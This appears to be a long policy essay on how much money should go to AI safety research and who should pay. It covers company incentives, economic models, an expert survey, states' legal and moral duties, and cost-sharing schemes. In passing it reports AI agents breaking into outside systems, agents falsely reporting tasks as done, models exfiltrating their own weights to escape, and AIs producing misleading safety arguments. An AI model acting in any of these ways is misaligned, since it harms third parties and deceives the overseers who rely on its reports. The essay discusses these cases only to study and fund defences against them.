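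Companies have reasons to keep the details of their safety spending private, since rivals would learn something about their plans from a budget. They also have a reason to count generously when they publish a figure. Blomquist and colleagues warn about "safety-washing", in which companies describe capability research as safety work. A useful figure would need a common definition of safety research and someone outside the company to check it.

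Grant records can therefore give a misleading picture of which research gets done. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although the subject gets 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. This is probably because companies pay for much of the work themselves.

### Compared with the cost of building AI

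Reuters reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. The six funders in the table gave less than 5 per cent of that amount that year. The American centre's 2026 budget would have covered about seven hours of those expenses.

Neither comparison is exact. Operating expenses include sales, the cost of serving customers and Anthropic's own safety research, so they overstate what it spent on making AI more capable. But Anthropic is only one company, and adding spending by OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would make outside safety funding look much smaller. Including the companies' unpublished safety budgets would raise the safety total, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

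Britain divides its spending more evenly between AI research and safety. Its main public plan for AI research is worth £1.6 billion over four years, an average of £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute equals about 30 per cent of that yearly average.

A low ratio doesn't prove that safety research needs more money, because some problems are cheap to study and money may not help solve others. How much is worth spending depends on what the research can achieve.

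### Why companies might pay anyway

Companies are less indifferent to safety than the free-rider argument can make them sound, because few customers will keep paying for an agent that deletes their files or invents results. If a company sells $20 billion of AI services a year and loses 5 per cent of those sales because its agents are unreliable, fixing them would be worth up to $1 billion a year, even if rivals later copied the method.

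This incentive has already produced useful research. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed ways of training models on people's judgements partly to make AI safer, and those methods helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Investors evidently expect some safety work to be profitable too, since *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. A publicly traded company also has a reputation to protect, and a serious accident could cost it far more than the research that would have prevented it.

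Commercial incentives work best when the customer suffers from a fault and can see it. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and Services Australia, but neither was a customer the agents were working for at the time. The break-ins did some damage to OpenAI's reputation, but only after people found out.

Companies also learn little from sales about faults that agents conceal, such as the false reports of success that Zhang found. A customer who can't tell a finished job from a convincing false report will pay the same for both, so a company can increase its sales by making agents seem more reliable without making them more reliable.

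A fault that appears once in ten million tasks will hardly affect sales, yet it would occur 100 times a year in a system that handled a billion tasks annually. If one of those failures could shut down a power grid, the company would learn almost nothing about that risk from customers' experience in ordinary years, and the damage might exceed what the company could pay.

Companies also have less reason to fund research that could delay a profitable product, or that concerns systems nobody will sell for several years. Some do it anyway, as Anthropic did when it paid for and published its own experiments on self-replication, even though the results were bound to worry people. But a company under pressure from investors can cut such work without losing customers.

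## How much safety research is worth paying for?

Proposals for public spending on safer AI in the United States range from a few hundred million dollars a year to hundreds of billions. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much research would lower the risk, neither of which anyone has measured.

### The value of removing a small risk

American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. This figure, called the value of a "statistical life", reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the worth of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

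*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), applies this figure to AI. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spending that much can be reasonable because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, and people could spread the payments over a decade or two.

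Research would probably remove only part of the risk. A programme that lowered it by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 a person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans. Spread over ten years, that is $340 billion a year. If the programme had only a one in ten chance of working, it would be worth $34 billion a year, about 19 times what the six large funders expect to give in 2026.

These sums are upper limits, not recommended budgets. If $5 billion a year would achieve the same reduction, paying $34 billion would waste the difference.

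The method could overstate the value of safety research. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and those estimates do not apply to large ones, since hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. This error should be modest for a risk reduction of 0.1 points. The method could also understate the value, because it leaves out everyone outside the United States, about 96 per cent of humanity, and everyone not yet born.

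### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones points out that Americans have already paid a great deal to reduce a smaller risk. During the pandemic they gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that whole risk would have been worth $30,000 a person. The lost output was about $3,400 a person, so the sacrifice was worthwhile if it removed at least a ninth of the risk.

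Jones concedes that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. More importantly, safety researchers have no count of the catastrophes they have prevented, whereas staying at home plainly kept people from catching the virus, and the daily death count gave some idea of whether it was working.

### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones imagines a typical person who divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time, a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Its probability is

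δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^G.

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, G is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year of GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending one year's GDP would then lower the risk to 0.75 per cent, and spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625 per cent.

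The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones's results are very high:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
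| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations, at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent, and between the two in only 1.8 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

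The answer is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones's approximate test is that spending makes sense only if

ξ × T × W > 1,

where T is the number of years and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective. In either case the best amount is nothing.

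The factor of ten in this test looks like a mistake. Ten years of spending removes more risk than one year, but it also costs ten times as much, and the test seems to count only one year's cost. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model, that lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Without the factor of ten, the baseline product is 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be zero, and most of the simulations would probably also give zero.

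This undermines the case for spending 8 or 16 per cent of GDP, but not for spending far more than today. The risk could be higher than 1 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, the corrected product is 1.5, so some spending is worthwhile even if research is as ineffective as the baseline assumes.

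Research may also be more effective than the baseline assumptions imply. Under those assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 900,000. Nobody has data to estimate ξ, so Jones chose a starting value and varied it widely.

A rougher calculation in the same paper gives a more believable figure. It also relies on a guess, that raising spending by 1 per cent would lower the risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its current level. Multiplying that ratio, 0.01, by a 1 per cent risk and by the value of a life, about 180 years of average consumption, gives 1.8 per cent of a year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person. Spread over the decade, that comes to $34 billion a year for the whole country, the same as for the programme with a one in ten chance of working.

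### Breaking even without a catastrophe

Another approach is to start with a budget and ask what would have to be true for it to be worth spending. The research organisation RAND does this for a $10 billion national programme in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026). According to a summary, the study tests whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. People can therefore use this method even if they disagree about the chance of extinction.

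If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a $10 billion programme would break even by preventing 1,000 deaths, equivalent to lowering every American's risk of dying by one in 340,000. It could also pay for itself by preventing ordinary accidents. If faulty AI cost the country $20 billion a year, research that cut those losses by 5 per cent would save $1 billion a year and repay the $10 billion in ten years, ignoring interest. If the research had only a one in ten chance of success, it would have to cut the losses by half when it succeeded to break even over the same period.

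Losses on this scale are plausible. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a future of frequent AI accidents, each costing millions to billions of dollars. None would be a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel much of the benefit of using AI. Coefficient Giving and Longview, both large safety funders, helped fund this work, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

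The risk of a single large accident might be enough to justify a $10 billion safety research programme. International Business Times' *AI Is Looking To Supercharge America's Productivity* (2026) reports scenario modelling that puts American losses from one major AI-related disruption at between $11 billion and $85 billion. To break even, the programme would have to lower the chance of such a disruption by 12 percentage points at the high estimate, or 91 points at the low one.

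Better estimates of the damage would narrow that range. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help estimate what a disaster would cost, but not how much research would reduce the chance of one.

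Break-even analysis can persuade people who think extinction is a fantasy. It doesn't show that $10 billion is the right amount, since $1 billion might prevent most of the same accidents. Companies also have their own reasons to prevent failures that annoy customers, so a government that counted those benefits in full would be attributing to its own spending work that companies might have done anyway.

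### Which research $10 million would advance

The effects of research funding are hard to measure in any science. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* on the returns to government research warns that researchers in the field cannot answer basic questions about what the money produces, for whom, how soon, and compared with what alternative. Safety research is even harder to evaluate because the worst disasters it aims to prevent have never happened.

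Expert opinion is a weak substitute for such measurements, but it helps in comparing projects. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas on two scales from 1 to 5. "Importance" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

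| Area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings on each scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding abilities that tests have missed | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Preventing a model from taking its own weights | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

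Of the 53 experts, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. They were less hopeful about security. Preventing a model from taking its own weights would remove one of the main ways it could escape, but the experts who rated this area doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues think security problems like this probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

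Nine of the 15 most promising areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms instead of removing their causes. A test can show that a model is dangerous and so justify keeping it off the market, but it does not make the model safe.

There are reasons to be cautious about these ratings. Only about a tenth of the 515 researchers invited took part, and some averages are based on three people's ratings. The experts mostly rated fields they knew well, so many had a professional interest in saying that more money would help. They also answered between December 2024 and early March 2025, when AI agents were much less capable than they are now.

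The survey also covers only small sums. Giving $10 million to each of the 105 areas would cost $525 million a year, less than a third of what the six large funders expect to give in 2026. The results support many modest grants, but we can't tell from them whether the next $30 billion would achieve anything.

Experts also disagree about which technology deserves the research. The New Lines Institute (2026) calls for $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. It argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. If that is right, power grids and hospitals may eventually need a different kind of AI, but someone would still have to supervise the models in use until then.

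### Researchers and computing power

O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers among the main obstacles to progress. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing, spending $10 billion a year would require 10,000 researchers, about a hundred times the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

When skilled people are scarce, extra money may only raise their pay. Suppose the field's salary budget doubles while the number of qualified researchers grows by a quarter. Average pay rises by 60 per cent, and funders get a quarter more research for twice the money. Over time, higher pay should attract more people and help keep researchers from leaving for capability research.

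Many people want to enter the field. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports more than 3,700 applicants to one fellowship programme, though the fellowship is for policy work and applicants are not yet trained researchers. Experienced researchers would have to spend time teaching newcomers, which would slow their own work at first.

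Public money could also displace private money. ARI, an American AI policy group, argues that it doesn't have to, because the National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But biotechnology had universities that could train scientists in large numbers. A new government AI laboratory might instead hire people away from the safety teams at AI companies. Those hires would not increase the total number of researchers, though their research might be easier to publish.

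Computing power is quicker to buy, but outside researchers also need access to the strongest models to study them, and the companies that own the models control that access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidising this access. Inside a company, extra computing power for safety has to be taken from capability research or from customers. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

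### Research that backfires or goes unused

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, as training on people's judgements did. Forecasting new abilities ranked first in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but one respondent worried that the capability advances it enabled could offset its safety benefits.

A funder needs to consider how a discovery would affect the speed of AI development as well as the safety of a given model. For example, a method might cut the risk from a dangerous level of AI from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, but also help companies reach that level a year sooner. Without the method, other researchers would have had an extra year to reduce the risk. If they would have cut it by a tenth, to 4.5 per cent, the risk is still half a percentage point lower with the method. If they would have cut it by a quarter, to 3.75 per cent, the method has made things worse.

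Other research may improve a company's reputation more than its models. For example, scores on a safety test may rise just because newer models are better at tests in general, and a company can present this as progress on safety. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can have a reason to understate their models' abilities in order to meet regulatory standards. Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety work is mainly for show. One useful sign is whether the results ever lead a company to delay a release or change a model.

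Even excellent research has no effect if companies ignore it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. If the research programme worth $3.4 trillion has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and companies then have a one in two chance of adopting the results, its expected value is $170 billion, or $17 billion a year.

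Laws could raise the chance that safety methods are adopted. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts on legal measures because their effectiveness is uncertain. A legal requirement to use a method is useless until someone has developed it, so a government that pays only for research or only for enforcement may get little from either.

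### Using AI to do the research

If AI could do safety research by itself, the shortage of people would matter much less, and funders could get more research by buying computing power. AI already does parts of the work. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra in the study of computing shares and to write the simulations, then checked all of its output. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI agents for much of its analysis. In both cases, people chose the questions and were responsible for the answers.

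Checking becomes harder as the volume of research grows. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 ideas for making models safer, and ten of them work. It reports those ten correctly but also reports 2 per cent of the failures as successes, about the rate at which Zhang found severe misreporting in coding sessions. That adds about 20 false successes, so two-thirds of the reported discoveries are wrong, and someone would have to test all 30 again to find the ten that work.

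Automated research should help most where results are easy to check. If an AI finds a way past a model's safeguards, a person can test it. An argument that a new model has no harmful goals is much harder to check, and an AI with harmful goals of its own would have a reason to produce a misleading one. More computing power could make easily checked research much cheaper without doing much for research that is hard to check.

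### Paying in stages

Funders don't have to choose the final amount now. Take a programme that would cost $500 billion and has a one in ten chance of producing the $3.4 trillion benefit. On average it returns $340 billion, so paying for all of it at once loses $160 billion. Now suppose that a $5 billion pilot would reveal whether it was going to work. The funder would go ahead only in the one case in ten where it would, for an average gain of

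0.1 × ($3,400 billion − $500 billion) − $5 billion = $285 billion.

Real pilots produce less certain results, but the same reasoning supports increasing a budget as evidence arrives. A group that builds a tool for monitoring agents could hide known examples of misconduct in the records and count how many the tool catches. If the number rises, the funder has a reason to pay for more work. Research on understanding a model's goals has fewer clear milestones, so this approach could leave it underfunded even if it matters more. A five-year pilot would also be of little use if dangerous systems arrived in three years.

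### Poverty and present harms

Safety research could be worth its cost and still not be the best use of the money. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans will pay to protect themselves, but lives in poor countries can be saved for far less. Suppose malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, as common estimates for the most effective health charities suggest. The $1.75 billion that the six large funders expect to give in 2026 could then save 350,000 people. To match that, a year of safety research would have to lower the chance of everyone on Earth dying by about one in 23,000. At $10 million for each American life, the same spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by only one in 1.9 million.

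The evidence for malaria nets is also much better, because researchers have compared deaths in villages that received nets with deaths in villages that did not. The estimated benefit of safety research is a guess multiplied by a very large number, so anyone who wants a bigger budget can justify it by raising the guess.

Defenders of safety research can reply that ignoring the risk means guessing that it is zero, which is harder to defend now that AI agents have attacked real companies. But those attacks don't show how likely a catastrophe is. A second reply is that a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing. Counting even one such generation nearly doubles the best share in Jones's model, but people disagree about how much weight to give the unborn. Malaria programmes also couldn't keep saving lives at $5,000 each with unlimited money, because each life becomes more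 expensive to save as they reach remote places.

Some critics would rather spend the money on reducing harms that AI already causes, such as fraud with cloned voices or algorithms that wrongly refuse benefits. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues shows how research priorities can neglect these harms. A research area earned a high rating only if work on it could prevent more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and they acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent views on privacy and fairness.

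The two goals partly overlap. A tool that catches an agent lying about finished work protects customers today and might one day expose a more dangerous deception. But research on whether a superintelligent system would accept shutdown won't restore anyone's benefits. Reducing many present harms also takes money for things other than research, such as officials to hear appeals. Jackson makes a related case for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents that research cannot prevent.

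The importance of the comparison with malaria nets depends on who is paying. A foundation can choose freely between nets and safety research, so it should be able to explain why it expects the research to do more good. A government rarely funds safety research from its foreign aid budget. It is more likely to be choosing between that research and other ways of protecting its own citizens, such as flood defences or safer roads, on which it already spends closer to $10 million per life saved. A safety programme that is less cost-effective than malaria nets could easily be more cost-effective than those.

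## Do states have a duty to fund safety research?

A government may agree that safety research is worth its cost but prefer to spend the money on flood defences. If it has a duty to fund the research, that preference doesn't justify refusing. No treaty states such a duty, although international law lends some support to the view that states must find out how dangerous the AI on their territory is. The moral case is stronger, especially for the few states that host frontier AI companies. But it supports a duty to make sure the research happens, and taxes are only one way to pay for it.

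### Where prudence stops

Self-interest can justify public funding even if states have no duty to provide it. A government that cares only about its own citizens should pay for research that protects them at a reasonable price. When most of the benefit goes abroad, self-interest may not justify the spending, but a duty could.

Suppose a $10 billion American programme would prevent 600 expected deaths in the United States and 14,000 elsewhere, roughly in proportion to population. If each American life is valued at $10 million, the benefit to Americans is $6 billion, so a purely self-interested government would reject the programme. If the government gave foreign lives even a tenth of that value, the total benefit would be $20 billion and the programme would be worthwhile.

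A government can cancel funding for safety research more easily if the funding is only a prudent policy than if it is a duty. Critics could call the decision unwise in either case, but if the state had a duty, the people it left exposed could also say that it had wronged them.

### What a state owes its own people

Most political theories hold that a state must protect people from serious dangers they can't deal with themselves. A household can buy a smoke alarm, but it can't test whether the AI running its power grid will follow engineers' instructions. The state has usually also permitted the danger, and it taxes the companies that create it.

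States have a duty to fund safety research only if the danger is serious, research would reduce it, and nobody else will do enough. The last condition is fairly easy to establish for harms to people and organizations that aren't an AI company's customers, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia. Estimates of how much research would lower the risk of a catastrophe are mostly guesses. The duty is therefore clearest for a basic level of public expertise, enough to test models and check what companies claim about them. This reasoning doesn't settle whether a country should spend $1 billion or $30 billion, and a country where thousands die for lack of clean water can reasonably deal with that first.

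### Foreigners and future people

Someone in Kenya bears some of the risk from a model trained in California, but has no vote on how California or the United States regulates it. Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. When the United States pays for malaria nets, it is helping people abroad, but making American AI safer is closer to avoiding harm to them, like repairing the brakes on your lorry before driving through someone else's village.

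If that is right, the comparison with malaria nets matters less for a state that hosts frontier companies. A lorry driver can't justify skipping the repair by saying that donating the money would save more lives. But the driver could leave the lorry at home, and a state could likewise meet its duty by forbidding a dangerous system. A state that hosts no frontier company has less of this kind of duty, because it isn't the one creating the risk.

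Duties to future people are harder to establish. If AI killed everyone, later generations would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people by preventing their existence. But a loss of control might leave people alive under systems that nobody could correct. Their descendants would exist and be worse off, so a duty to them doesn't depend on that dispute.

International lawyers already use a similar idea. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice linked fairness between generations to the idea that people now alive are trustees for humanity. The court treated this as a guide to interpreting existing rules, which is weaker than giving future people a separate right.

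### When other states pay, and when they don't

In the earlier example of ten states and a $1 billion research programme, a state that lets the other nine pay gets the whole benefit for nothing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a joint effort owe their share of it. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that others can't oblige you to contribute by giving you something you never asked for. In his example, your neighbours take turns running a loudspeaker that entertains the street, and you don't owe them a day of your time just because you sometimes enjoyed it.

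Nozick's reply has some force for a small state that never asked for the research and did nothing to create the danger, but little for the United States or China, whose companies make the research necessary.

It is less clear what a willing state owes when others refuse. If four of the ten won't pay, the other six can cover the cost for about $167 million each and still gain about $133 million each. That is unfair to them, but their citizens shouldn't lose protection because other governments behave badly. If nine refuse, the last state would lose money by paying for everything. It might then reasonably fund only cheaper research and try to persuade the others to contribute.

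### Three objections to public money

Companies should deal with faults in their own models at their own expense, because they create the risk. But regulators can't enforce a requirement for "effective" human oversight until somebody has worked out how to measure it, and if companies did all the research, regulators would have to rely on them for the evidence. A government could still make companies pay for independent research, for instance through a levy.

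Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, suggest that developers should have to prove a system safe before they sell it, because developers know the most about their own systems. This would move much of the cost of research to companies. They acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Someone independent would also have to judge the proof.

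Opponents of regulation have less reason to oppose research. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar McGinnis's argument that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. Regulators won't learn more unless somebody pays for research, and research doesn't take any product off the market in the meantime.

Another worry is that taxpayers would subsidise some of the world's richest companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) raises this worry about public schemes to compensate people harmed by AI. Governments run such schemes for vaccine injuries, but vaccination clearly benefits the public, and it is less obvious why public money should underwrite a private technology.

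The objection is stronger for compensation than for research. A compensation fund pays for damage that a company would otherwise cover, so the company has less reason to be careful. A published method for detecting deception helps companies, but it also helps regulators, hospitals and anyone else who has to decide whether to trust a model. A grant to repair one company's product would be a plain subsidy. Governments can avoid most of the problem by paying only for work whose results they can publish, and by charging companies for tests of their own models.

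Public money may also steer research towards military uses. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably is useful to both hospitals and weapons makers. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

Some of that work protects people. But researchers who depend on a defence ministry may struggle to publish evidence that the army's own system leaves commanders with too little control. This is a good reason to fund research through several bodies, including some outside government, and to set written limits on military work. It isn't a reason for states to pay nothing, because armies will fund the research they want either way.

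### What international law requires

States have long had a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice stated the rule in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. It might cover an AI agent that runs in one country and breaks into a government portal in another, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. But the rule offers weak protection here because it applies only when a state knows about the activity, and OpenAI itself took weeks to notice the breach.

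Environmental law is more demanding. In its climate opinion, the United Nations court held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and must take more care when the harm is more likely or more serious. Scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse delay. Due diligence also requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge the likelihood and seriousness of the harm.

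This is about as close as international law comes to a duty to do research. The court was interpreting environmental law, so applying its reasoning to AI requires an analogy that no international court has yet endorsed. Even then, the duty would cover research that measures a danger, such as testing whether models can copy themselves, but not clearly research that removes the danger, such as finding ways to make models accept shutdown. On remedies, the court held only that states should use readily available technologies. A state also would not have to pay for the measurements itself, since it could order companies to supply them.

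Human rights law applies to AI more directly, because it covers threats to life of any kind. The United Nations Human Rights Committee monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In its 2019 guidance on the right to life, the Committee tells states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private companies, as long as the burden isn't disproportionate. The duty extends to activities on a state's territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. States should also make contingency plans where necessary, including for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

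A catastrophe that experts disagree about may not count as "reasonably foreseeable". Druzin and colleagues argue that it can, because the threat does not have to be certain or imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered a complaint about sea levels 10 to 15 years ahead, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to reservoirs and waste sites near people's homes. The sea-level case supports their argument less than it seems to, because the committee found no violation of the right to life, on the grounds that Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained.

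Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI and keep assessing its risks, but they leave the form of regulation open and don't argue for a duty to fund research. European judges give states considerable freedom to choose how they protect life, so a government could answer a complaint by pointing to a licensing law instead of a research budget.

Even if states have such a duty, it would be hard to enforce. The committee's guidance and the climate opinion do not bind states as a treaty does, and China has signed the civil and political rights treaty but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state as customary law. They describe the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first binding international treaty on the technology's risks. The convention requires its members to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but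 it sets no research budget.

A state would be most vulnerable in a legal case if it hosted a frontier AI company but employed nobody who could judge the company's models. It could hire its own testers, make the company pay for outside ones, or share the work with another government. Any of these might satisfy the law, so the state's legal duty is more to understand the models than to fund safety research.

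### Splitting $10 billion

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about who should pay to reduce a shared danger, and philosophers have given them three main principles. Under the *contribution* principle, those who caused the problem pay. Under the *benefit* principle, those who gained from the harmful activity pay, even if they didn't cause it. Under the *ability to pay* principle, those who can best afford it pay.

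Henry Shue argued in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that contribution to the problem and ability to pay each imply that rich industrial countries should bear most of the cost of dealing with climate change. Simon Caney's *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010) combines the two principles. It holds that polluters should pay first, unless paying would push them into poverty, and that the wealthy should cover the rest, with more expected from those whose wealth came about unjustly.

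For AI, dividing the funding by contribution gives different shares than dividing it by ability to pay, because some rich countries do little frontier development. The table divides $10 billion a year both ways, using the location of AI computing power to measure contribution and economic output to measure ability to pay.

| | Share of AI computing power | Pays | Share of world output | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
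| United States | 75% | $7.5bn | 26% | $2.6bn |
| China | 15% | $1.5bn | 17% | $1.7bn |
| European Union | 5% | $0.5bn | 18% | $1.8bn |
| Everyone else | 5% | $0.5bn | 39% | $3.9bn |

The figures are rounded. The computing shares come from Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters, which covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. New data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere have probably changed these shares since. The output shares reflect recent International Monetary Fund figures at market exchange rates.

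The United States would save $4.9 billion a year if states paid by output instead of computing power. The EU would pay $1.3 billion more and the rest of the world $3.4 billion more. China would pay only $0.2 billion more, so on these figures the main argument would be between the United States and its allies. Adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries raises China's share to about 20 per cent and lowers America's to about 15, which would give China more reason to prefer paying by computing power.

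Computing power is an imperfect measure of a state's contribution to AI risk. An American company's data centre in Norway counts towards Norway's total, and a careful company may create less danger than a reckless one with half the chips. States would also have a reason to under-report their chips. And while greenhouse gas emissions have already done harm, a state's contribution to an AI catastrophe is only a share of the risk.

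By the benefit principle, climate philosophers mean that the more a state benefits from a risky activity, the more it should pay. For AI, this would probably leave the United States with the largest bill, since most of the leading companies and many of their shareholders are there, but nobody has a good measure of how much users elsewhere gain. If the principle instead meant the benefit of being protected, and every life counted equally, India would pay about four times as much as the United States because it has about four times as many people.

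A reasonable compromise would collect half the money by each rule. The United States would then pay about $5.1 billion, China $1.6 billion, the EU $1.2 billion and everyone else $2.2 billion (the total is off slightly because of rounding). States would pay more for permitting the most dangerous work, and other rich states would still contribute. Poor countries such as Malawi should be exempt, leaving the $2.2 billion to richer ones such as Japan and Britain.

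The climate opinion gives this compromise some support. The United Nations court found that "polluter pays" does not apply directly between states unless a treaty includes it. But it described the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which bases a fair division on both past contributions and present capabilities. The court also held that countries' capabilities can't be judged only by whether they count as "developed" or "developing". That matters for China, which has the world's second-largest economy and still calls itself a developing country.

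Even under the computing rule, the United States would pay about 0.025 per cent of its output, or $22 a person. It can afford that, but Congress would have to accept other countries having a say in how the money is spent.

### How three other bodies are paid for

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gets most of its budget of more than a billion Swiss francs a year from its member states, which each pay roughly in proportion to national income. They pooled their money because none wanted to pay for the accelerators alone, and a shared computing centre for safety research could work the same way. CERN's founding convention also excludes work for military purposes and requires it to make its results available. Similar rules for the centre would answer part of the objection about military steering. But some safety findings would also make AI more capable, so they could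 give one member an advantage over the others in a way that measuring a particle's mass does not.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Its members must contribute to a regular budget, on a scale based on the one used for United Nations dues. Most help for poorer countries comes from a separate fund that relies on voluntary payments. Compulsory funding is the better model for AI, because an inspector who depends on gifts has to worry about offending donors.

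The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs that developing countries face in complying. Developed countries finance the fund according to the scale used for United Nations dues, and agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and has received money from the fund, which would be hard to defend for AI. The fund mostly helps countries adopt existing substitutes, so a similar fund for AI would be well suited to spreading safety methods but poorly suited to developing new ones.

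None of the three spends close to $10 billion a year, and joint funding of AI safety research has started with far less. When ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, they announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). China was not a member.

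### The Venice proposal

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued at their September 2024 meeting in Venice, asks states to prepare jointly for emergencies and to require developers to show that their most capable models are safe. It also proposes Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research.

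The signatories want the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but they don't name the fraction. If that spending were $200 billion a year, 5 per cent would be $10 billion, and the one-third share some researchers propose would be about $67 billion.

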